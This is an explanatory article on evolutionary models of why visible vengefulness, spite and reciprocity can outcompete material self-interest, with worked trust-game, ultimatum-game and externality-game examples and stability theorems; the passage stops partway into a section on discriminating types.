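# How visible vengefulness can outcompete self-interest: evolutionary models and their evidence

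## Why costly revenge is a puzzle and how the evolution of preferences is modelled

Revenge means harming someone in return for a harm they have already done. The avenger at least spends time and risks a fight, and revenge doesn't repair the original harm, yet people still want it. Economists who study the evolution of preferences use tools from biology to ask how this desire can last when people who act on it seem to end up worse off than those who let the matter drop. In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) argue that unless something offsets the fitness lost through revenge, meek people should have displaced vengeful ones long ago.

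Kinship and repeated dealings explain a good deal of costly social behavior, but not in one-off encounters between unrelated people, which humans are unusually good at benefiting from. Caring about others could explain it there, but Friedman and Singh point out that such caring is unstable by itself, because those who care a little less take a little more and out-earn the rest. Vengeful people could hold these exploiters in check. But punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so the less vengeful out-earn the more vengeful, and vengefulness is unstable too.

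### A trust game with punishment

Friedman and Singh study the problem in a small two-player game between Self and Other. Self can opt out or trust Other, who then cooperates or defects. If he defects, Self may inflict a harm h on him, losing c times h herself. The payoffs are material, meaning they measure what a player actually gains or loses.

| What happens | Self | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Self opts out | 0 | 0 |
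| Self trusts, Other cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Self trusts, Other defects, Self lets it go | −1 | 2 |
| Self trusts, Other defects, Self punishes | −1 − ch | 2 − h |

In the first case, Self is a materialist, meaning that she wants only her own material payoff. Game theorists solve a game like this from the last move backward. After a defection, Self's payoff is −1 − ch, which is highest when h is zero, so she does not retaliate. Other foresees this and defects, because defecting pays 2 and cooperating pays 1. Self foresees the defection and opts out, because opting out gives her 0 instead of −1. Both players get 0, although each would have got 1 if Self had opted in and Other had cooperated.

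Self is able to deter Other, since any harm above 1 would leave a defector worse off than a cooperator. With c at one half, a harm of 2 would reduce Other's payoff to 0 and lower Self's by 1. But once Other has defected, Self has no reason to accept that loss, and Other knows it. Announcing the punishment beforehand does not help, because it changes no payoffs. Threats evidently do work, though, and economists are still trying to explain why. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers a theory in which communicated threats act through beliefs and emotions in settings where standard analysis predicts no effect.

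The backward solution is stricter than the usual standard in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, Self opts out and Other plans to defect. In another, Self trusts and plans to inflict a harm of 2 on a defector, and Other cooperates. Neither gains by deviating from this second equilibrium, because Self never has to carry out her plan and so it never lowers her payoff. Solving backward rules it out because Self would abandon the plan if Other defected.

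Self sometimes has to decide whether to punish because Others make mistakes. A tremble is an accidental choice of an action the player did not intend. In Friedman and Singh's example, Other means to cooperate but oversleeps or gets stuck in traffic. If Others tremble one time in twenty, a Self who responds by inflicting the harm of 2 loses an average of 0.05 per encounter by punishing, while a Self who forgives avoids that loss.

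### Commitment, emotion and the history up to 1992

The economist Thomas Schelling studied empty threats well before anyone modelled them in evolutionary terms. His central idea was that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he recalled that it dated from graduate school. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated it with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he will not pay it, and a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or refuse to sell.

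The bet is a commitment device, something that makes a player carry out a threat or promise it would otherwise abandon. It works only if the seller can see it, because a secret bet limits the buyer's options without gaining him anything. Schelling noted that the seller can also defeat the bet by paying the third party to release the buyer.

Schelling remarked in passing that someone making a threat that would hurt them to carry out might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage. This option, he added, "is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." He then moved on to contracts and reputations, but the later literature grew out of the possibility that a taste for revenge could itself be the commitment device. An angry person's commitment doesn't depend on a third party whom an opponent could buy off.

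Gary Becker's 1976 article on altruism showed how a preference that seems to disadvantage its holder can benefit them through other people's responses, though it did not discuss revenge. *Rotten kids and altruism* (Collins, 2011) recounts an example in which an egoist could gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. The altruist has been giving the egoist money and would give less after such a loss. The egoist would therefore end up worse off if he acted, so he refrains, and the altruist's generosity has saved her $5,000. Collins also shows that this restraint is fragile. If the two sums were reversed, the egoist would act, and in a group of ten, any one egoist's share of the gifts would probably be too small to restrain him.

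In the 1980s Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank added emotions to the explanation. Hirshleifer treated them as guarantors of threats and promises. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled tastes that survive because they commit people to actions that will later look unattractive, and stressed the advantage of being known to blush in situations that require trust. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe the resulting theory as one in which emotions act as internal commitment devices. For example, a home seller who flies into a rage at a low offer may get a better price than a calm one.

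The formal method dates from a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. According to *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), Güth and Yaari proposed deriving preferences as the stable result of an evolutionary process instead of taking them as given. They analysed a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences, and found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) then applied the method to retaliation for harm that can no longer be prevented, which a materialist Self declines to carry out in the trust game.

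### The indirect evolutionary approach

In classic evolutionary game theory each individual inherits a strategy and plays it mechanically. In the indirect evolutionary approach individuals inherit preferences, and choose for themselves. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Draw a population of preference types, for example 90 percent materialist Selves and 10 percent vengeful ones.
2. Match the players, usually at random.
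3. Solve the game for each match, using what the players want.
4. Count what they materially gain or lose, and leave satisfaction out. A Self who inflicts a harm of 2 at c = 1/2 scores −2, however much she enjoyed it.
5. Raise the shares of the types that earned more than average, lower the rest, and start again.

Steps 1 to 4 happen quickly and step 5 slowly, so preferences stay fixed while people play and change only over generations. Preferences can be inherited genetically or culturally. Alger and Weibull note that economists seldom model inheritance explicitly and instead use material payoff as a proxy for evolutionary success. Other versions change how players are matched. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), players choose their partners, so their preferences also affect whom they meet.

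Materialists need not win this contest, even though they alone aim to maximise their material payoff, because preferences affect payoffs in two ways. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates a direct effect, the loss from not choosing the materially best action, from an indirect effect, the change in how the opponent acts. A gain from the indirect effect can outweigh the direct loss.

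Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes two people who fish the same lake. Someone who fishes with effort x beside a neighbor with effort y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Two materialists each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose a mutant instead maximizes her own payoff minus half of her neighbor's, and that her materialist neighbor can see this. In equilibrium, she chooses an effort of about 4.52 and he reduces his to about 3.87. She earns 16.02, slightly more than the 16 she would earn as a materialist. If he had stayed at 4, her extra effort would have reduced her payoff to 15.73, so she gains only because he fishes less. Two such mutants on the same lake earn only 14.81 each. With these payoffs and random matching, the mutants' share of the population would rise to about 13 percent and stop there.

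The usual rule for step 5 is the replicator dynamics, under which a type's share x changes at a rate of x times its payoff minus the population average. If every Other defects and a fraction x of Selves trust anyway, the trusting Selves earn −1 against an average of −x. Their share therefore changes at the rate x(−1 + x) = −x(1 − x) and shrinks toward zero.

Many papers skip the dynamics and ask whether a type is evolutionarily stable, that is, able to resist invasion by a small number of any other type the model allows. For strategies, write V(a, b) for the payoff to playing a against b. Mutants start out rare, so nearly every opponent is a resident, and payoffs against mutants matter only to break a tie. A resident strategy r is therefore stable if, whatever the mutant strategy m,

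either V(r, r) > V(m, r), or these two are equal and V(r, m) > V(m, m).

Suppose every Self either always opts out or always trusts, and every Other defects. Opting out is then stable, because it earns 0 and trusting earns −1. The test for stability is harder to pass for preferences, because players may change their behavior when mutants appear, and Alger and Weibull require the resident type to earn strictly more than mutants in every equilibrium that could result.

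A population is therefore not stable when two types earn the same payoff. If every Self opts out, a vengeful Self earns the same 0 as a materialist one, so their shares can change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

The assumption that matters most for revenge is implicit in step 3. It concerns observability, the chance that a player knows its partner's preference type before acting. When observability is 1, Other knows whether this particular Self would punish him, and when it is 0, he knows at most what share of Selves would. Visible vengefulness can benefit Self because an Other who sees it cooperates. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) stresses that the approach has relied heavily on preferences that are at least partly visible, and that this leaves its results vulnerable to mimics, who show the signs of a type without having its preferences.

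As Friedman and Singh recount, Larry Samuelson raised this in 2001 as one of two challenges to the literature. The other was that modellers tend to test a favored preference against only a few rivals. This second challenge is serious for models of revenge, because a Self who would inflict a harm of 1.1 deters a well-informed Other just as surely as one who would inflict 3, and she loses less whenever a tremble (a mistake in play) leads her to take revenge. A population of fierce avengers can therefore become milder over time.

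### Vengeful, spiteful and reciprocal types

A vengeful type gains satisfaction from harming someone who has wronged it, even at a cost to itself. Friedman and Singh represent this satisfaction as a bonus to Self's utility, but not to her fitness, that grows with h and exists only if Other has defected. A spiteful type, like the mutant on Alger's lake, wants others to have less whether or not they have wronged it. This difference determines whether the threat of harm deters defection. If Self could also harm a cooperator, and spite led her to inflict the same h on everyone, Other would get 2 − h from defecting and 1 − h from cooperating, and so would always defect.

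Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, similarly distinguished settled malevolence or benevolence toward particular people from passions that respond to what someone has just done. He argued that either can survive against self-interested rivals only if the emotional party gains in material payoff as well as in feeling.

Reciprocal types are hostile to selfish partners but kind to kind ones. A reciprocal type in Other's role may repay trust because he likes to, without any threat.

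These types often behave alike. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Any of the three might reject a low offer. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used results from such games to estimate how much weight players put on an opponent's income. In his model, that weight depends partly on how altruistic or spiteful the player believes the opponent to be, so the same person could be generous to one opponent and harsh to another.

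### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical model can show whether a type resists invasion under stated assumptions and which assumption the result depends on, but not whether real people can observe as much about each other as the model's players do. Simulations help when the algebra becomes unmanageable, such as when there are many types or when individuals interact mostly with their neighbors. Their results hold for the settings tried, and a small change in the error rate or the set of types may overturn them.

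In an experiment, the researcher controls who sees what. Reed and DeScioli had people play an online ultimatum game for a dollar after watching a short video of the responder. The responder was an actress who made a preset demand with an angry or neutral face. When she demanded 70 percent, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference on average, which suggests that anger made a doubtful threat believable rather than simply frightening people into generosity. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a display of anger, but because the actress was following instructions, it doesn't show that people who display anger would reliably carry out their threats. A laboratory session is also too short for types to spread or die out.

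Field data come from places where people face the full consequences of revenge and families have lived with those consequences for generations. A man who kills to avenge an insult may want revenge for its own sake, or he may be protecting his reputation among neighbors he will meet again, out of material self-interest. These motives are hard to tell apart because a record of the killing looks the same in either case.

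## Worked models in which others can see a player's preferences

### A visible taste for revenge

An Other who faces a materialist Self in the trust game can defect without fear, so she opts out and both get 0. Suppose instead that Self enjoys getting even. Friedman and Singh give her a utility bonus of v ln h for inflicting a harm h on an Other who has defected, where v measures how vengeful she is. After a defection, her utility is

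U = −1 − ch + v ln h.

When she increases the harm h slightly, she loses c per unit and gains v/h per unit in satisfaction. She therefore raises h until c = v/h, so she inflicts a harm of v/c and loses v herself. With c at one half, a Self with v = 1 inflicts a harm of 2 and loses 1.

Other gets 1 from cooperating and 2 − v/c from defecting, so if he can see v, he cooperates whenever v is greater than c. Self foresees this and trusts him, earning 1, while a materialist in her position earns 0. Because Other cooperates, she never has to punish him and never loses the v that punishing could take from her payoff. If a share x of Selves are vengeful and the rest are materialists, x grows at the rate x(1 − x) under the replicator dynamics. This rate is positive at every share between 0 and 1, so the vengeful type takes over however rare it is at first.

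Friedman and Singh use the logarithm only for convenience. Their argument requires that the chosen harm and its cost rise with v, and that v vary widely enough. The threshold at v = c matters more, because a Self whose v is below it gains nothing from being vengeful. With c still at one half, a Self with v = 0.4 would inflict a harm of 0.8, leaving a defector with 1.2. Other would therefore defect, so Self opts out, as a materialist would.

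If nobody makes mistakes, every visible avenger above the threshold earns 1. When mistakes do happen, milder avengers earn more. With mistakes one time in twenty, an avenger averages 0.85 with v = 1 and 0.87 with v = 0.6. But if Other sees preferences perfectly, v falls only to just above c, because Other won't cooperate with anyone milder than that.

Güth reached a similar conclusion in his 1995 model of retaliation, in which players move in turn. Some players have an incentive to reciprocate harm, and mutants with that incentive reproduce more successfully. He analysed both players who do not know each other's incentives and those who know them, but he extended the model further only for those who know them.

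### Responders who refuse low offers

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, apply the same reasoning to an ultimatum game over 4 euros, with offers in whole euros. A materialist responder accepts 1 euro, so she never gets more. If the proposer can see that a responder would rather have nothing than less than 2 euros, he offers 2, and if she holds out for 3, he offers 3. When proposers can see these demands and care only about money, selection favors responders who demand more and more. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite Güth and Yaari (1992) for this result.

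Visible vengefulness weakens in the trust game but grows stronger in the ultimatum game. A Self who already deters Other gains nothing by becoming more vengeful, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game gains a euro for every extra euro she can credibly demand.

The proposer loses what she gains. In other games, commitment can benefit both sides. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a trust game in which the first player's 3 euros become 6 if handed to the second player. If the second player is committed to returning 4, the first ends up with 4 and the second with 2, instead of 3 and 0. But they stress that commitment can also evolve where it hurts the common good, as when a mafia boss kills underlings who bring in too little money. Other underlings then bring in more, and he profits, though extortion usually destroys more than it brings in. So the spread of visible vengefulness is not evidence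 that it helps the group.

It also matters whether people can choose their partners. Someone with money to entrust looks for a partner who is committed to returning it, which gives trustworthiness an additional advantage. Proposers, by contrast, would prefer to avoid responders who often reject offers, so a responder benefits from a reputation for rejecting offers only if proposers have to deal with her.

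Akdeniz and van Veelen also cite experiments that help separate vengeance from spite. Responders reject fewer low offers when a computer generated them or when the proposer's only alternative was even worse. A purely spiteful responder would have no reason to make these distinctions. They make sense if a taste for vengeance evolved to influence proposers, because the threat of rejection can only influence someone who has a choice.

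### Altruism and spite in the externality game

A vengeful Self cares about Other's payoff only after he has wronged her. The economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied types who care about it all the time. In their externality game, each player chooses how much of some activity to undertake. A player who chooses x against an opponent who chooses y earns

x(k − x + my),

where k is positive and m measures how the opponent's activity affects her. The fishing lake described earlier is this game with k = 10 and m = −0.5. As DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton recount in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bester and Güth found in 1998 that altruism is stable when m is positive. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the model in 2000 to negative m, where spite is stable.

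A player's type is the weight a that she puts on her opponent's payoff. She maximizes x(k − x + my) + ay(k − y + mx), so she chooses

x = [k + m(1 + a)y]/2.

Her opponent, with weight b, chooses y = [k + m(1 + b)x]/2. Each unit she adds to x therefore changes y by m(1 + b)/2. The weight that earns her the most is the one that leads her to the best point along his response. There, a small increase in x has two effects on her material payoff that cancel out. Her own action changes it by k − 2x + my, which by her choice rule equals −amy. His reaction changes it by mx times m(1 + b)/2. Setting the sum to zero gives

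ay = xm(1 + b)/2.

If everyone is of the same type, then a = b and x = y, so a = m(1 + a)/2, and the stable weight is

a = m/(2 − m).

The stable weight is −0.2 when m = −0.5 and one third when m = 0.5. The table shows each player's earnings in units of k squared. The "entrant" type has the stable weight.

| Player and opponent | m = −0.5 (entrant is spiteful) | m = 0.5 (entrant is altruistic) |
|---|---|---|
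| Materialist facing a materialist | 0.1600 | 0.4444 |
| Entrant facing a materialist | 0.1607 | 0.4463 |
| Materialist facing an entrant | 0.1558 | 0.4649 |
| Entrant facing an entrant | 0.1563 | 0.4688 |

When m is negative, a spiteful player earns more than a materialist would, whether her opponent is a materialist (0.1607 against 0.1600) or spiteful (0.1563 against 0.1558). Spite therefore spreads through the whole population, and everyone ends up with 0.1563 instead of 0.1600. The payoffs to the two preferences form a prisoner's dilemma. When m is positive, altruism spreads for the same reason, and everyone ends up richer.

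A player can be too spiteful. Against opponents with the stable weight of −0.2, a player with a weight of −0.4 earns only 0.1558, about the same as a materialist. The mutant on the lake, whose weight was −0.5, was also too spiteful, so her type stalled at 13 percent of the population.

### Why some departure from self-interest usually pays

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that the advantage underlying these examples extends well beyond their specific formulas. The model adds to a player's material payoff a "disposition", which can be any smooth distortion of what she wants, such as spite or overconfidence. A number measures the disposition's strength and direction, with zero representing a materialist.

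The proof compares the direct and indirect effects of a very small disposition. The direct loss, from the change in her own action, is negligible because a materialist in equilibrium already chooses her best action, and her payoff changes smoothly around it. The indirect effect, from her opponent's response, need not be negligible, because he chooses what is best for himself. So a small disposition in one direction or the other raises her payoff.

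In the externality game with m = −0.5, a player with a spiteful weight of −0.01 gains about 47 times as much from a materialist opponent's retreat as she loses from her own overexertion. At a weight of −0.2, she gains only about 2.5 times as much as she loses.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every combination of game and disposition, where "almost every" has a precise meaning similar to "with probability one". So a population with a full range of visible types never settles into pure materialism, as long as types that earn more grow faster. By the same reasoning, someone can usually gain by hiring an agent whose preferences visibly differ from their own.

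The theorem does not determine which direction is advantageous. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion article by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), gives a formula for the direction in symmetric games with a single equilibrium. By this formula, altruism is advantageous if the players' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each player wants to do more when the other does more. Spite is advantageous if the actions are substitutes, as on the lake, where one person's extra fishing makes the other fish less.

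The theorem gives less support for vengefulness than its breadth suggests, because it covers only games in which players adjust their actions continuously and choose something short of an extreme. In the trust game, Other either cooperates or defects, and a Self with v slightly above zero has no effect on his choice. Vengefulness benefits Self there only because a large enough v makes Other cooperate, and this has to be shown separately for each game.

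### Caring about relative payoffs

*On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) considers people who care about both what they earn and how it compares with the average. Such a player will give up a little to reduce the others' earnings by more, so in a two-person game she behaves as if she put a negative weight on her opponent's payoff. The paper identifies broad classes of symmetric games in which these players earn strictly more than opponents who care only about their own earnings. Some of these games have strategic complements and others have strategic substitutes, with further conditions on how actions relate to payoffs.

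In one example, people divide their resources between private consumption and a public good. Those who care about relative payoffs contribute less and enjoy the same public good, so they get higher payoffs than the others. In another, two countries are in an arms race, and the one that wants to outdo its rival arms more heavily and gets the higher payoff.

The advantage does not always hold. In the paper's game of hawks and doves, two players who both yield get 10 each, and two who both fight get 1 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 15 and the other gets 5. In one equilibrium the materialist fights and the envious player yields, because even someone who hates falling behind may prefer getting 5 to fighting back and getting 1.

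This result is compatible with the finding that altruism pays when actions are complements, even though an arms race is a game of complements, because the two results rest on different measures of success. In the externality game with m = 0.5, a player with a weight of −0.2 who faces a materialist earns 0.4404, while he earns 0.4328. But two materialists earn 0.4444 each, so she would have earned more by not being spiteful. If pairs form at random in a large population, most materialists meet each other and earn 0.4444, and her type dies out.

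Koçkesen and colleagues instead suppose that each generation plays a single game together. A player's preferences can then spread if she does better than the other players, even if she makes everyone poorer, herself included. Friedman and Singh mention a related result by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler, who found in 1999 that vengeance can survive in small groups, where an avenger can reduce others' fitness by more than her own. In a large population, harming an opponent gives her almost no advantage over everyone else, so visible hostility helps her only if it leads others to treat her better.

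### Reciprocal types

In the lake example, spiteful players prevail, but their spite leaves everyone poorer. *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (Sethi and Somanathan 1999; journal version 2001) lets the weight a player puts on an opponent's payoff depend on the opponent's type. Reciprocal players put a negative weight on the payoffs of materialists and a positive weight on those of sufficiently altruistic people. Levine's model of experimental play used a similar idea.

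The externality game with m = −0.5 illustrates why this combination does so well. Suppose reciprocal players put a weight of −0.2 on materialists and 0.2 on each other. The first few meet almost only materialists and treat them as a spiteful player would, so they earn 0.1607 while the materialists earn 0.1600. Once reciprocal players are common, they mostly meet each other and earn 0.1627, while a materialist among them earns 0.1558, so their advantage is about ten times as large as it was at first.

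Reciprocal preferences lower total wealth when they are rare and raise it when they are common. A reciprocal player and a materialist together earn 0.3165, less than the 0.3200 that two materialists earn, but two reciprocal players earn 0.3254. Sethi and Somanathan prove that reciprocal preferences can invade a population of materialists in a class of games in which payoffs depend on a player's own action and the total of everyone's actions. They find the same reversal in efficiency. They conclude that the survival of reciprocity depends less on the details of selection than that of pure altruism or envy, because reciprocity can invade under random matching and could also persist if selection favored richer groups.

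Reciprocity requires players to know more about each other's preferences than vengeance does. In the trust game, Other only needs to know whether v is greater than c, and Self doesn't need to know Other's preferences because she reacts to what he has done. With reciprocity, both players must know what kind of person they are facing before either acts.

Something close to reciprocity can emerge even when no type is hostile to anyone. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulate players who put a weight between 0 and 1 on their opponent's payoff and the remaining weight on their own. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation pays 4.5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who puts a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 on her opponent's payoff then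 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. She can cooperate with people like herself, and she withholds cooperation from players she can see are materialists, who would defect against her anyway. In the simulations, materialists lose ground to such types. The assumption that individuals can recognize each other's altruism is crucial, according to Salahshour and Couzin.

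### What the models assume

All these results assume that players work out an equilibrium and play it. This makes materialists easy to exploit, because a materialist on the lake fishes less when its neighbor is spiteful. DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who commit to a fixed action regardless of whom they face. If the residents always choose 0.4k, which is what materialists choose against each other, a newcomer with a weight of −0.2 earns 0.1596, rather than the 0.1607 she would earn against materialists who adjust to her. The residents earn 0.1600 among themselves, so she cannot invade.

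With such players allowed, the weight m/(2 − m) is no longer the only stable outcome. If the mental effort of responding to opponents lowers payoffs even modestly, the fixed action becomes the only stable strategy in a single game. But people play many different games, and remembering a separate action for each also takes effort. When that effort lowers payoffs enough, DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulated populations converge on players who use the same weight in every game.

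The players also see each other's preferences perfectly. On the lake, this assumption is less demanding than it sounds. Two neighbors who know nothing about each other could respond each day to what the other did the day before, and within a few days they would fish almost the same amount as if they had known each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues offer this kind of adjustment as one justification for assuming equilibrium play. But it does not help a vengeful Self much. Her neighbors can watch her fish every day, but they see her take revenge only after someone has wronged her, and her threat benefits her most when nobody does. They must therefore learn about her temper in some other way, such as from her face or from what she did to someone else.

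Finally, each model allows only a short list of types. The trust game varies the strength of one desire, and the externality game varies one weight. Adding another type can overturn a stability result. For example, reciprocal players who give spiteful players the same weight as materialists, −0.2, can invade the population of spiteful players that the formula identified as stable. They earn 0.1563 against the residents, the same as the residents earn against each other, but 0.1627 against their own kind. DiGiovanni and colleagues raise this objection to the whole family of models, because once any preference can arise, a population with an inefficient outcome is not stable.

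## General theorems on visible preferences when any preference can arise

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let a newcomer have any utility function over the outcomes of the game, rather than one from a short list of types. She may be spiteful or altruistic to any degree, want to lose, or not care what happens.

The rest of the model follows the usual indirect evolutionary approach, applied to symmetric games with a finite number of actions. In the version relevant here, each player sees the other's utility function. A configuration consists of the types present, their shares of the population, and the equilibrium that describes how the types play against each other.

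A configuration is stable if it meets two conditions. First, all the types present must earn the same payoff, because otherwise their shares would change. Second, when a few entrants with a different utility function arrive and the residents keep treating one another as before, no resident type may earn less than the entrants. This standard is more lenient than evolutionary stability in that entrants who only match the residents' payoff can stay. But if a resident and an entrant could play several equilibria, the second condition must hold in all of them.

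### The secret handshake

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that with full observability a stable configuration must be efficient, meaning that everyone earns the highest material payoff that two players using the same strategy can get. The idea behind the proof appears earlier in Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), which considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some of which give higher payoffs than others. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If everyone chooses B, a lone A-player gets nothing, so A cannot spread. Robson's mutant carries a signal, the "secret handshake", that does not lower its payoff, and looks for the same signal in others. It chooses A against players with the signal and B against everyone else. It therefore earns 1 against the residents, as they do against each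 other, and 2 against its own kind.

In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, players need no separate signal because their preferences are visible. Suppose the residents all have one preference type and earn less than the efficient payoff, and a few entrants arrive who are indifferent among all outcomes. Any action is a best response for the entrants, so in one equilibrium they copy the residents when they meet residents and play the efficient strategy with each other. The residents have no reason to react, because they care only about outcomes and face the same action as before. The original configuration is therefore unstable, because the entrants earn as much as the residents do against residents and do better among themselves.

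The Prisoner's Dilemma that Salahshour and Couzin simulated shows the size of the advantage. A player's material payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4.5 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Materialists always defect and earn 1. Entrants who defect against materialists but cooperate with each other earn 1 + 3.5e, where e is their share of the population. At a share of 1 percent, they earn 1.035. Their advantage is tiny at first because they seldom meet each other, and it grows with their share.

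An indifferent player has no particular reason to behave this way. In another equilibrium, she cooperates with the materialists and earns nothing from them. The theorem needs only one equilibrium in which the residents earn less than the entrants, so it shows that entrants can displace an inefficient population, not that they will. In this game, though, less contrived entrants can also displace the residents. A player who puts a weight of 0.15 on her partner's payoff defects against a materialist and is willing to cooperate with her own kind.

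An efficient outcome is certain to be stable if it is also a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which a player who deviates alone is worse off. Residents can sustain it with a utility function that makes them always choose the efficient action. An entrant who does anything else against them earns less than the efficient payoff, and entrants matched with each other cannot earn more than it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is efficient but not a Nash equilibrium, so residents need a more specific preference to sustain it.

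### The one type that sustains cooperation

Residents who sustain cooperation must be willing to cooperate with each other and not let anyone earn more than 4.5 against them. Unconditional cooperators fail the second requirement, because a visible defector earns 5 from each of them. Making their commitment visible does not help, because it shows the defector that defection is safe. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model this weakness by letting people delegate a Prisoner's Dilemma to an AI system that is visibly unable to defect. Conditional cooperators adopt the system, selfish people exploit them, and the share of conditional cooperators falls until nobody wants the system.

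Conditional cooperators do better, but most of them are still too trusting. A player who puts a weight a on her partner's payoff, with a between 0.1 and 0.2, is willing to cooperate if her partner cooperates with probability at least 2 − 10a. An entrant can defect as often as that limit allows.

| Resident's weight on partner's payoff | Lowest chance of cooperation she accepts | Most an entrant can earn from her |
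|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 4.55 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 4.5 |

Only the last resident is safe from entrants. She is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when her partner is sure to cooperate, and otherwise strictly prefers to defect. She therefore always defects against an entrant who defects even one time in ten, and that entrant earns an average of 0.1.

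No other utility function would work, even outside this family of weights. A resident who strictly preferred to cooperate with a sure cooperator would also cooperate with someone who defected rarely enough. One who strictly preferred to defect against a sure cooperator would never cooperate with her own kind. And if she did not strictly prefer to defect against a defector, she would cooperate with one in some equilibrium.

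Partial defectors, who exploit players with a weight of 0.15, hardly ever arise in Salahshour and Couzin's simulations. Their model allows weights from 0 to 1, and mutants draw theirs at random, but only a weight of exactly 0.1 makes a player willing to mix cooperation and defection against someone certain to cooperate. The conditional cooperators therefore owe some of their success to the model's limits on which preferences can arise.

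Trembles make the stable type a little more forgiving. If every player who means to cooperate defects by accident one time in twenty, nobody can cooperate with a probability above 0.95. The safe weight is then 0.105, which makes a resident indifferent when her partner cooperates with probability 0.95.

Robson reached a different conclusion about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In his model, mutants achieve cooperation only temporarily, because a mimic can send their signal without losing fitness and then defect. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya rule out mimics by assuming that players observe each other's preferences directly.

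In some games, no single type passes the stability test. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 8 and a lone cooperator 0. Two players using the same strategy do best by each cooperating three quarters of the time, which earns them 3.25 on average. Residents who do this must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting when their partner also cooperates three quarters of the time. They could therefore always cooperate with an entrant who plays that way, and the entrant would earn 4.25, more than the 3.25 residents earn with each other.

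### What efficiency means for vengefulness

Spite that makes everyone poorer fails the efficiency test. On the fishing lake, spiteful residents earn 0.1563k², while entrants who act like residents when matched with them but restrain themselves when matched with each other can earn up to 0.1667k² in the latter matches. The spiteful type looked stable only because the model excluded such entrants.

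Visible vengefulness escapes this objection because its threats deter defection, so Self seldom has to carry them out. Applying the theorem to the trust game, however, requires allowing for two roles. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) does this by drawing the players from separate populations, each with its own types. With full observability, a stable outcome must then be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. The outcome in which Self opts out and both get 0 is unstable, because a few new Selves and Others could recognize one another, trust and cooperate, and earn 1 each.

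These newcomers need no taste for revenge, so the theorem favors trust without showing that vengefulness produces it. The same outcome could arise if Others simply like to repay trust. But a population that relied on their goodwill would be vulnerable to partial defectors, as the overly trusting cooperators were. A materialist Self gains from trusting anyone who cooperates more than half the time, so an Other who visibly cooperates 60 percent of the time wins her trust and earns 1.4, compared with 1 for a steady cooperator. If Self would inflict a harm of 2 after each defection, the same Other earns only 0.6. Vengefulness thus protects the efficient outcome against partial defectors whom a materialist would still trust.

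Efficiency does less to determine how players divide a gain. In the ultimatum game, every accepted split of the 4 euros is Pareto-efficient, because one side can get more only if the other gets less. The theorem therefore cannot show whether responders who hold out for 3 euros will outcompete those who settle for 1.

Tu and Juang show that a Pareto-efficient strict Nash equilibrium is stable with two populations but can be unstable with three or more. Mutants in different roles can then deviate together, each recovering in some matches what it loses in others, and upset the equilibrium even when every deviation hurts all who take part in it.

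### Types that discriminate between opponents

In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, preferences depend only on outcomes. A resident's preferences therefore cannot distinguish a stranger from one of her own kind if both take the same action, which is why the secret handshake works. The reciprocal types of Levine and of Sethi and Somanathan do make this distinction. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) allow preferences to depend on the opponent's type and keep the rest of the model.

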